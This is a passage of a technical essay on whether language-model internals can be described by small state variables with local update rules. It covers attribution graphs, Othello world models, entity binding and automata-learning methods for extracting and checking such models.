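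Adding features would reduce the unexplained share only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of active features reduces it by about 9%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained share would take about 200 times as many active features, and the rules would no longer be short. Enlarging the dictionary without activating more features works better, but halving the unexplained share would still take a dictionary about 76 times as large, if that trend also continued.

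Errors can also concentrate where an explanation matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace how the refusal began.

The graphs normally leave out inactive features too, although a complete update rule must include what keeps a feature off. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise be active.

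Interventions support the graphs over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and measured the effects on other features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. When they changed activations and looked one layer later, the predicted and actual changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A rule that is accurate for one step can therefore give poor predictions when it is applied over many steps.

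### How attention selects the parents

Fixing the attention pattern leaves out another part of the rule. Suppose "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph shows only that this prediction came from the earlier word "Sally", not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving out constant and error terms, the score that a head gives to an earlier position is

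score = sum over i and j of a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W d_j)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the current position, b_j is the activation of feature j at the earlier position, d_i and d_j are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a few kinds of feature pairs account for most of what happens. First-name features at "Sally" match features at "Aunt" for titles that come before names. The heads copy this information to "Sally", which gains features for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to names, especially names of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only in the input to these heads, Haiku predicted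 common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

This rule is fairly short, even though "Sally" could have been anywhere in the text. As in Guestrin and colleagues' factory example, many parents are possible but only a few matter at any one time, and here the features determine which.

The method does not fully explain an attention pattern, because a high score at one position lowers the share of attention the others receive. Heads may also compensate for each other. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get their result, and they suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head attends to it instead. This is consistent with their finding that they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they held the attention of the others fixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* approaches the same problem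 without a replacement model, by looking for small subspaces whose contents cause a head to attend from one token to another.

### Whether the rules hold across prompts

An update rule has to hold for all prompts, but an attribution graph describes only one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

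Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this kind of overlap on six tasks, using sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. For each example, they selected the most influential 10% of the scored features. On average, 17% of these were also selected in at least half of the task's examples, ranging from 41% for addition to between 2% and 5% for logic and science questions. For whole attention heads and feedforward layers, the overlap was at least 91%, but largely the same heads and layers appeared in every task.

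Results from one task suggest a reason for the low overlap. The model reads a sentence that mentions two names, repeats one of them, and has to be completed with the other. Removing the 256 features that the examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's most influential features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

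We should expect low overlap if features are values instead of variables. The rule "copy the name that occurs only once" could be the same for every sentence, but a graph of features would show different connections for "Mary" and "John". Low overlap therefore does not prove that the rules change.

A better test keeps the target fixed and compares its parents across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does something close to this by tracing the inputs to probes for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment across 100 prompts. The graphs shared a core set of features but differed in the peripheral ones. The features that best predicted a probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. But a random feature rarely appears, so even a core feature could be missing from many graphs.

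When one transcoder feature affects another at the same position without going through attention, the strength of the connection depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues studied these fixed connections in Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Features for pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, feed into features for a sum that ends in 5. The features for pairs are much like the rows of an update table, which would need 100 rows to cover every pair of last digits. A parallel set of features estimates the size of the sum.

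Interventions on the sum 36 + 59 were consistent with this account. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, doing so suppressed the whole path for the last digit but left the path for the approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

Outside such a narrow domain, the fixed connections are much harder to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, so interference gives almost every pair some connection, including pairs that are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together removed many of the irrelevant ones, but this method handles inhibition poorly, because two features are rarely active together when one reliably switches the other off. Ameisen and colleagues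 therefore describe their attribution graphs as only locally valid.

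## Evidence from board games, pretrained models and text about many entities

Researchers can test a factored description most directly when they already know which variables a model should track, as they do with board games. In Othello, each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty, so a list of joint states would have 3^64 entries, or about 3 × 10^30. A description with one variable per square needs only 64 × 3 = 192 values.

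The game's update rules are also local. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and all the discs trapped this way change color. For a given player and move, whether a disc changes color depends only on the squares along one line, at most seven including the disc's own square.

### The board inside an Othello model

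In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model's only input was the names of the squares where players put their discs. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a model whose training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

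A linear probe misclassified more than 20% of the squares, but a probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. To test whether the model used this encoded board state, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. For boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 with the change and 2.59 without it.

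The result for impossible boards is good evidence for separate variables, because a model that recognized only whole boards would have nothing stored for a board that never occurs. A model that stores each square separately can represent such a board as a new combination of square states.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe can recover the board state if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's. Their probe was right for up to 99.6% of squares. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Black discs belong to the current player on odd moves and to the opponent on even moves, so a linear probe for black would have to respond to "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, which a weighted sum cannot do.

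With the right variables, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding one vector at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's color, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

The model represents the game's variables, but it computes them afresh at each position from the list of moves instead of updating them after each move as the game does. It cannot work through the moves one at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square outside the center is empty if nobody has played there. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention layer, but identifying the colors of the pieces took several more layers.

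From about the middle of the game, the model also often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler circuit may be enough when few empty squares are left. Editing the model's representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods, and the 64 variables do not explain everything it does.

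*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear board representations also appear in other networks, even a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and that they grow stronger in deeper models.

### Legal moves without a coherent state

A model can choose legal moves without knowing the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

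Their own tests use the definition of a state as a class of histories with the same possible continuations. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

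Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of turns. The map has 4,580 intersections, so there are almost 21 million combinations of current location and destination. But the true system can be described with just those two variables, and the destination stays the same throughout a ride.

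| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The true map scores 1 on both new tests. A low compression score means something about the route, besides the current location and the destination, affects which turns the model allows. A probe cannot detect this because it tests whether a variable is present, not whether the output depends on that variable alone. In a factored description, these extra influences would be variables missing from the list.

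The flaw has practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with the model's lowest-ranked legal turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. Even when they replaced half of the turns, 93% of the random-walk model's routes were still valid.

The Othello model trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on tournament games failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. Random play reaches the same position by many routes, which probably helps a model learn that the route does not matter. Most text is more like tournament play, because people write with a purpose. The results from random games may therefore overstate how cleanly a language model separates the current state from the history. In the same study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle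 that had enough clues to fix the arrangement of three people, but scored only 0.21 for compression.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found another sign that models represent the board imperfectly. After training on all the synthetic games, the models chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. A model that represents the board exactly should find the second move about as easy as the first. For chess, *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a stricter test than checking for legal moves, because models have to reconstruct the exact board from the moves, for earlier positions as well as the final one.

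### One board for two sets of rules

A language model also has to infer which rules apply to the text it is reading. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied this by training transformers on two variants of Othello at once. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs it catches. In another, the caught discs disappear.

The models represented the board in much the same way for both games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as that game's own probe. Chawla and colleagues also tried a variant with the standard rules but scrambled names for the squares, and the model learned the same structure in different coordinates. The variant's directions for the squares had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with the standard ones. After a rotation of the activation space, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

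Some openings are legal in both games but lead to boards that differ on some squares. An ideal predictor's beliefs about those squares then do not factor, because learning the color of the disc on one would reveal something about which game is being played, and so about the others. Chawla and colleagues found that the representations of the two games differed mainly at squares where the rules were likely to conflict. A circuit in the middle layers represented which game was being played, and steering it controlled which rules the model applied.

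The state therefore resembles one variable for each of the 64 squares plus one for the game, which affects how the model treats the squares. When the two games differed sharply, the model committed to one early. This is simpler than tracking the correlations, but the model may commit to the wrong game.

### Two timers in one document

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, built two variables into their documents because nobody has a list of the variables that a pretrained language model should track in ordinary text. Each document has 48 short sentences, such as "The lamp is bright" and "Der Fluss ist breit". The language switches between English and German every three sentences, and the topic switches between house and field every four. Each schedule starts at a random point, so the time since the last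 language switch gives no information about the time since the last topic change.

The two timers count the sentences since each kind of change, and the main analysis used the values 0, 1 and 2 for both. Zhang and Marin-Llobet ran ten pretrained models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters on the documents. At the end of each sentence, they took the residual stream vector from the middle layer, and they averaged these vectors for each value of a timer. The three averages for each timer define a plane. Zhang and Marin-Llobet then removed one timer's plane from all the vectors and trained a new linear decoder on what was left. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, and the numbers in parentheses are the share of the accuracy above chance that was lost.

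| Timer | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% (84% lost) | 88.8% (1.6% lost) |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% (57% lost) | 48.1% (2.8% lost) |

Each timer depends mostly on its own plane, although the topic timer was hard to decode even before any plane was removed. The planes are not perpendicular, and the smaller angle between them averages 53.9°, compared with 79.7° for unrelated planes. A decoder given only the topic plane can also recover the language timer, with more than a third of the above-chance accuracy of a decoder given the language plane.

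These findings are compatible because removing one direction from a vector at 54° to it leaves about 81% of the vector's length, and a new decoder can compensate for the loss. The planes therefore share information that the decoder can also recover from elsewhere.

Part of the overlap seems to be a general code for how recently something changed. Zhang and Marin-Llobet fitted a single plane to six kinds of event, including changes of language, speaker and punctuation. This shared plane recovered 78.5% of the signal in the planes they fitted to each kind separately.

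If the two timers make separate contributions, the average vector for language timer a and topic timer b should be

μ(a, b) = m + u_a + v_b

where m is the overall average, u_a depends only on the language timer and v_b only on the topic timer. Fitted to half of the documents, this sum explained 81.0% of the variation among the nine joint averages in the other half. Using a separate average for each of the nine combinations explained only 78.2%, presumably because it also fitted noise. The sum is still only an approximation. Interaction between the timers accounted for 10.1% of the variation, about twice the 5.2% that would come from sampling alone, but far below the 50% for shuffled labels.

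The pattern held for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and for timers with up to 51 values, although the separation weakened slightly as the number of values grew. It also appeared in 3,000 human-written dialogues, with timers for a common type of utterance and for expressions of emotion. In these dialogues, removing the other timer's plane did 12.6% as much damage as removing the timer's own.

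It is less clear whether the models use these planes. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved a vector from the average for one timer value to the average for another, the decoder read the intended value in 94.2% of cases. All ten models also gave a language switch more probability when one was due. But moving the language timer from 1 to 2, the last value before a switch, did not consistently make a switch more likely. The effect was higher than that of an equally large change to the topic timer in five models and lower in the other five.

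The experiment is evidence that the activations contain separate timers, but it does not show that the timers affect the output separately. It also does not show how the model computes them. A model could add one to a stored timer after each sentence, or it could look back each time and work out how long ago the last change was.

### Beliefs and counts that affect the output

Other experiments on pretrained models have connected a stored variable to the output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, from September 2026, describes tests of six language models on sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that, linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the language model and the hidden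 Markov model.

The researchers then replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions, and the predictions moved toward those for the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not move them toward the same target. The interventions worked best in the last third of the layers. The timer experiment changed only one position in the middle layer, so its negative result may be due more to the intervention than to the timers.

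Recent letters alone account for part of the high R², since sequences in which each letter depended only on the previous one also gave high scores for most kinds of process. The study did not test processes with several factors, so it shows that a large model can form a belief about a new process from context, but not that it represents several such beliefs separately.

In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. They traced one variable, the number of characters in the current line, to the model's decision about when to start a new one. The model computes this count by adding up token lengths and represents it as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Sparse features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, like the tiles that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Attention heads compare the count with the line width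 to estimate how much room is left.

The model then represents the remaining room and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Interventions supported this account. The rule for breaking the line is close to local because it depends on two small variables. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen reported in 2026 that language models reuse a small circuit for counting down across tasks, so some rules of this kind may apply to more than one variable.

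### Which shape is red?

In the examples so far, a researcher could list all the variables before the text begins, whether they are 64 squares, two timers or a character count. But in ordinary text, any sentence can introduce a new person or object with its own properties.

Suppose a text describes a red circle and a blue square. If the model's state were just the sum of the features "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", it would be the same for a blue circle and a red square. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. With five shapes in five different colors, 5! = 120 scenes would have the same sum. Recording which property belongs to which object is called binding.

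Giving each pair of features its own direction would solve the problem, but 1,000 features have about a million ordered pairs. A cheaper method uses slots. If x and y are the sums of features for two objects, a network can store

r = x + Ay

where the matrix A moves the second object's features to new directions. "Red" then has one direction for the first object and another for the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call such directions echo features, and they point out that dictionary learning would list them as separate features.

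In a factored description, the separate entries are correct, because the color of object 1 and the color of object 2 are different variables. But an analyst who does not know A cannot tell that the two entries mean the same thing and that they may follow the same rule.

Echo features could also make interventions misleading. A probe may read one copy of a property while later layers use another, so the best direction for predicting the model's behavior may not be the best one for changing it. This could also explain the timers that changed in the decoder but not in the output.

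### Binding by labels

Slots work only if the network has enough of them for all the objects in the text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose a more flexible mechanism. Given the text "The coffee is in Box Z and the stone is in Box M," the model assigns each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID, that is independent of the pair's contents. The activations at "coffee" and "Box Z" both carry one label, and those at "stone" and "Box M" carry another. To answer what is in Box M, the model selects the attribute whose label matches that of Box M.

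The model finds the attribute by its label rather than its position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations of two attributes, the model still matched each attribute with its original entity.

The labels may be less abstract than this suggests. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear. Moving an entity's activation along the main direction of this subspace changed the model's answer to match. If the label is this order, it is itself a state variable, with values such as "first" and "second". Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a circuit, reported by Prakash and colleagues in 2024, that seems to store the position of another token, much as a pointer in a program stores a memory address.

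Binding IDs are a problem for the premise that dictionary learning can find the state variables. A binding ID only has to differ from the others in the same text, and it has no meaning outside that text. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the vectors for these IDs could be effectively random, leaving dictionary learning no regular pattern to find. A dictionary could then contain every property in a text and still not show which property belongs to which object.

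### Rules over objects

Planning languages describe systems with many objects using rules with blanks. For example, the rule load(package, truck, place) requires the package and the truck to be at the same place, and it puts the package in the truck. With 100 packages, 10 trucks and 20 places, this one rule stands for 20,000 specific actions. Filling in the blanks gives an ordinary factored transition system with 110 variables, one for each package and truck.

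Such languages usually fix the list of objects before the first action, whereas a text can introduce a new character at any point. A transformer can record that character in new rows of its stored keys and values, which grow with the text. The number of entities in a context window is also finite. The state at any moment can still be a combination of small variables, but the list of variables depends on the text.

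Binding therefore rules out describing a language model's state as either a fixed product of variables or a plain sum of features. It is still consistent with small variables that follow local rules, but the description needs variables for each entity, labels that connect them, and rules that apply to every entity of a given kind.

Unlike the fixed product, the extended view predicts that a model uses the same rule for different entities. Binding IDs that do not depend on the entity are some evidence for this, and the low overlap Li and Subramani found between examples of the same task is compatible with it.

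Park and Choi tested a related prediction using only the models' behavior. They started from lifted inference, a method that does a calculation once for a whole group of interchangeable objects and splits the group when new evidence separates them. They taught models a broad rule about the remainders of numbers without showing them a certain subgroup, and the models often extended the rule to that subgroup. When the models then learned that the subgroup was an exception, whether through further training or from examples in the prompt, their answers for other numbers often changed too. The models seem to share a rule across cases but have trouble splitting a group, which an exact system of rules over objects would have to do.

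Rules over objects are also harder to check than the rules of a fixed product. To apply a rule about Box M, the model must first find the rows that belong to Box M, which could be anywhere in the text. As in the "Aunt Sally" example, there are many possible parents, even if only a few matter at any one time. A readable rule has to describe how the model finds those few and what it does with them.

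## Extracting a factored model and checking it

The evidence so far comes from researchers who looked for particular variables inside a network. To use a factored description, someone would also have to assemble the variables and rules into a complete model, confirm that it matches the network, and answer questions with it. Computer scientists have methods for all three tasks, but developed them for circuits, protocols and software.

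### Learning an automaton from queries

In active automata learning, an algorithm infers a machine by choosing inputs and observing outputs. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the machine on one input string and returns the output. An equivalence query compares a proposed automaton with the machine and returns a counterexample, an input on which their outputs differ, if one exists.

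The classic algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, keeps a table of outputs with a row for each input string and a column for each continuation. It treats strings with identical rows as one state. This applies the definition of a state as a class of histories to a finite list of continuations. Each counterexample adds strings to the table, which may show that the algorithm had merged two different states.

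Weiss and colleagues used a trained recurrent network as the machine. They answered membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they compared the proposed automaton with their division of the network's vectors into regions. When the two disagreed on a string, the researchers ran the network on it to find out which was wrong. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but agreement between the automaton and the regions does not prove that either matches the network. The method still found strings that some networks misclassified despite 100% accuracy on their training and test data.

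### One learner for each part of the output

L* produces a single automaton. *Learning Product Automata* adapts this kind of learning to machines whose output comes in parts, such as the eight bits of the register machine. Each part gets its own learner:

1. Each learner sends membership queries to the machine and keeps only its own part of the output.
2. When every learner has a proposed automaton, the algorithm combines them into a product and makes an equivalence query.
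3. If there is a counterexample, at least one part of the output is wrong. The algorithm sends the counterexample to the learners responsible for the wrong parts, while the others wait.

The process repeats until no counterexample remains. The number of membership queries a typical learner needs grows with the square of the number of states. The 8-bit register machine has 2,048 states, and the square of that is about 4.2 million. Its eight components have 16 states each, and the squares of those add up to 2,048. The actual difference in queries was smaller but still large. The table compares the product learner with TTT, a more efficient successor of L* that learns a single automaton. The last three machines are benchmark circuits.

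| Machine | States | Components | Queries, product learner | Queries, single learner | Actions, product learner | Actions, single learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit register | 2,048 | 8 | 3,289 | 34,024 | 41,732 | 651,678 |
| mark1 | 202 | 8 | 13,027 | 15,192 | 117,735 | 252,874 |
| keyb | 41 | 2 | 12,464 | 6,024 | 153,809 | 265,805 |
| ex3 | 28 | 2 | 1,133 | 878 | 9,042 | 91,494 |

The queries in the table are membership queries. The actions are all the input symbols sent to the machine, including those in the random tests that replaced exact equivalence queries.

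For keyb, the product learner needed about twice as many membership queries as a learner for the whole machine. That is roughly the worst case for two components, because learning the whole machine includes learning each component, so neither component should need more queries than the whole. If both parts of the output depend on nearly the same states, the two learners repeat much of the same work. Even so, the product learner needed fewer actions in total on every circuit.

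While learning mark1, the algorithm at one point proposed a product with 58,128 reachable states, although the circuit has only 202. Unfinished components can reach combinations of states that the finished ones never would. In the register machine, for example, a mistake in one component's copy of the head would let that copy diverge from the others. The extra states do little harm if random tests replace equivalence queries, but they could make the product too large for a program that has to search it.

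The product learner also cannot find a cascade, because its components run in parallel and cannot read each other's states. For the three-bit counter, it would need automata with 2, 4 and 8 states for the lowest, middle and top bits, since each automaton must contain its own copy of any lower bits. That makes 14 states in total, compared with 8 for the single automaton. *Learning Product Automata* leaves cascades to future work.

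### When the components are unknown

*A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning Through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does not need the system to be divided into components in advance. The components move together on shared actions, like the truck and the package. The algorithm has to find out how many components there are and which actions each one takes part in, but a membership query only returns whether a sequence of actions is possible.

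In the main example, the action b is possible only after an a or a c, and d is possible only after a b. The algorithm starts by giving each action its own component, which amounts to assuming that the order of different actions doesn't matter. It then learns that the sequence ab is possible but b alone is not. The component for b receives a single b in both cases, so it cannot allow one and forbid the other. The algorithm therefore puts a and b in the same component.

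Next the algorithm learns that cb is possible too. Adding a component for b and c is not enough to forbid b alone. The component for a and b ignores c, so it has to allow b alone for cb to be possible. The component for b and c ignores a, so it has to allow b alone for ab to be possible. Only a component with all three actions can forbid b alone, so looking at pairs of actions would never have revealed the right grouping. When the algorithm later learns that abd is possible, it can link d to either a or b. Linking d to b gives the original two components, while linking it to a leads to unnecessary connections. The algorithm can't determine which choice is better, so its final components can depend on chance.

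The algorithm also cannot run one component separately. To find out whether a component allows a sequence, it has to build a matching sequence for the whole system that the other components allow. If it has not yet found one, the table entry stays unknown. When the system rejects a sequence, any of several components could be the cause, so the algorithm sometimes guesses wrong and has to go back and correct the guess.

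Henry and colleagues tested the method on more than 630 systems. For a model of producers and consumers with 30,344 states, it needed 2,454 membership queries, compared with 222,567,729 for L*. When given the components' actions in advance, it needed 1,269, so discovering the components only about doubled the number of queries. The method did worse on 328 models in which most events happen one after another, where it needed more equivalence queries than L*. If one part of a system finishes before another begins, the number of joint states is close to the sum of the parts' state counts instead of their product, so splitting the system into components saves few states.

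Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems*, study systems in which an action may also depend on how much time has passed. They tell their algorithm how many components there are and which actions belong to each. Within five minutes per system, the algorithm learned 213 of 240 random systems, while two methods that learn a single automaton learned 175 and 89. Its advantage came mainly from the larger systems. With four components, it learned 23 of 30, while the other methods learned 4 and 3. But the algorithm may never finish, because wrong guesses can keep forcing it to backtrack.

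Even a learned model that matches the whole system exactly may have the wrong parts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two components share an action, and one of them allows it only after a delay of more than five time units. Whether the other would allow it sooner never affects the system's behavior, so no query can determine this. So the variables inferred from a language model's behavior alone need not be the ones the network uses.

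### Splitting a random process

Language models produce probabilities, and so do the machines that Boyd and colleagues want to split. They start with several streams of symbols and try to work out which streams could be the inputs of a machine that produces the others. If a stream X drives a stream Y, then Y's past should reveal nothing about X's future beyond what X's own past reveals. They measure violations of this condition by

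acausality = sum over t of I(outputs before t; inputs from t on | inputs before t)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, given what follows the bar. For example, let X be a series of coin flips and let Y repeat each flip one step later. With X as the input, the acausality is zero. With Y as the input, X's past always reveals Y's next symbol, which adds one bit at every step. Only the first direction is possible.

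The algorithm looks for the smallest group of streams that all the others could drive, removes it as a module, and repeats the search on the rest. If the hidden states are known, a similar test checks that a module's current state contains everything from the past that matters for its future. In the Mars rover example, the algorithm first removes the camera images and the rover's position as one module, then battery and temperature as another, and finally the weather.

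The method requires estimating joint probabilities over long histories, which is hard, and searching through many possible groups of streams. Thirty streams have more than a billion subsets. Boyd and colleagues did not test the method on data, and they name trained world models and large neural networks as a priority for future work.

### What language models do not supply

All these methods need a system that already shows some division into parts. The product learner needs outputs in several parts, Henry and colleagues' method needs actions that some components ignore, and Boyd and colleagues' method needs separate streams. A language model reads and writes a single stream of tokens, and these tokens do not split into parts the way the artificial tokens of Shai and colleagues do.

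The vocabulary is also too large for current learning algorithms, which according to Henry and colleagues do not scale beyond a few hundred input and output symbols. L* needs a row for each pair of a known state and a symbol, so with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, even a ten-state automaton would need more than 500,000 rows.

Probabilities cause another problem. L* merges strings when their rows are identical, but a language model almost never makes exactly the same predictions after two different texts. Allowing small differences only partly solves this, because text A may be close enough to text B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart, so closeness does not sort texts into classes. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that exact learning is unsuitable for natural-language models because it scales badly with the complexity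 of the language, and instead groups the network's states with an unsupervised method.

Equivalence queries are the most serious obstacle. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. The proof relies on such a network being able to simulate any computer program if its numbers have unlimited precision. A single unit can then store a string of bits as the digits of one number, so a few units can serve as an unlimited memory. Even when only a finite set of strings matters, the problem is at least as hard as any that can be solved in exponential time.

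A real transformer has limited precision and a finite context window, so in principle someone could compare it with an automaton on every possible input, but there are far too many inputs, so researchers have to rely on samples. If the two agree on a million random texts, researchers can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in a million texts sampled the same way. The two could still disagree on unusual texts, including those written to make the model misbehave.

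### Features as output components

Nobody appears to have applied product learning, alphabet refinement or the decomposition of Boyd and colleagues to a trained neural network. Researchers could try this with dictionary features by recording the values of a set of features at each token and treating each feature, or each group that forms one variable, as a separate part of the output. These parts would serve as the output components in product learning and as the streams in Boyd and colleagues' decomposition.

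This proposal is untested, and the three-bit counter shows a problem it would face. A learner given only the tokens and one feature has to build an automaton that tracks everything affecting that feature. In Othello, the color of one square depends on the colors of other squares at earlier moves, so an automaton for that square would have to track much of the board. The rule for a square is short only if it takes the other squares' colors as inputs.

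Each learner would therefore also need the values of other features as inputs. Researchers could set these values by editing the activations, which would let them test combinations that rarely occur in text. But the edits would have to change variables the model uses, and many dictionary features have failed to meet that requirement. An edited combination might also produce activations unlike any the model normally has, and then researchers would learn little about its usual rules from its response.

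### Questions that stay hard

Even if the extraction gives a short, exact description, some questions about it may still be very hard to answer. For example, six counters modulo 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 that all start at 0 and advance together have 41 local states and 30,030 joint states. They first all reach their last values at the same time after 30,029 steps, so a program that simulates the counters to find that moment has to visit every joint state. With the first fifteen primes, there are 328 local states and about 6 × 10^17 joint states.

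Arithmetic provides a shortcut here, because the counters reach their last values together just before they all return to 0. The shortcut disappears with a small change to the question: if each counter accepts some of its values and rejects the others, do all the counters ever accept at the same time? This question can encode 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause holds, where each clause involves three variables.

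To encode the clauses as counters, we give each variable its own prime and let remainder 1 mean true and 0 mean false. For a clause about the variables with primes 5, 7 and 11, a counter modulo 385 determines all three remainders, so it can accept exactly when each is 0 or 1 and together they make the clause true. There is a moment when all the counters accept if and only if the clauses have a solution. A method that always decided in polynomial time whether such a moment exists would therefore prove that P = NP.

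The question is harder still for automata in general. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether several automata can all accept the same input is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Polynomial memory is enough here because a program that tries inputs symbol by symbol needs to store only the current joint state.

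The problem is hard because solving it can require determining whether a computation with limited memory succeeds. The contents of the computer's memory after every step can be written as one long input. A small automaton can check that one memory cell always changes correctly, given its previous value and those of its neighbors. With one automaton for each cell, an input that they all accept must be a correct record of a successful computation, so such an input exists exactly when the computation succeeds. The cells have few values and simple local rules, so a description can have the properties that make it readable and still be hard to analyze.

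Planning over variables is PSPACE-complete too. All these results are for the worst case, with difficulty measured against the length of the description. Given the full list of joint states, a program can search it in time roughly proportional to its length. Factoring makes the description shorter, but it doesn't necessarily make the search faster.

### Checking without listing the joint states

Engineers regularly verify systems with far too many joint states to list. They use the structure of the particular system and of the question they are asking about it.

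The simplest method is projection, which keeps only the variables needed to answer a question. These are the variables in the question, the variables used to update them, and so on. A question about the counter modulo 13 needs only 13 states. In the three-bit counter, a question about the middle bit needs only the lower two bits, but a question about the top bit needs all three. In the ring of 32 computers, a question about any one computer needs the variables of all 32.

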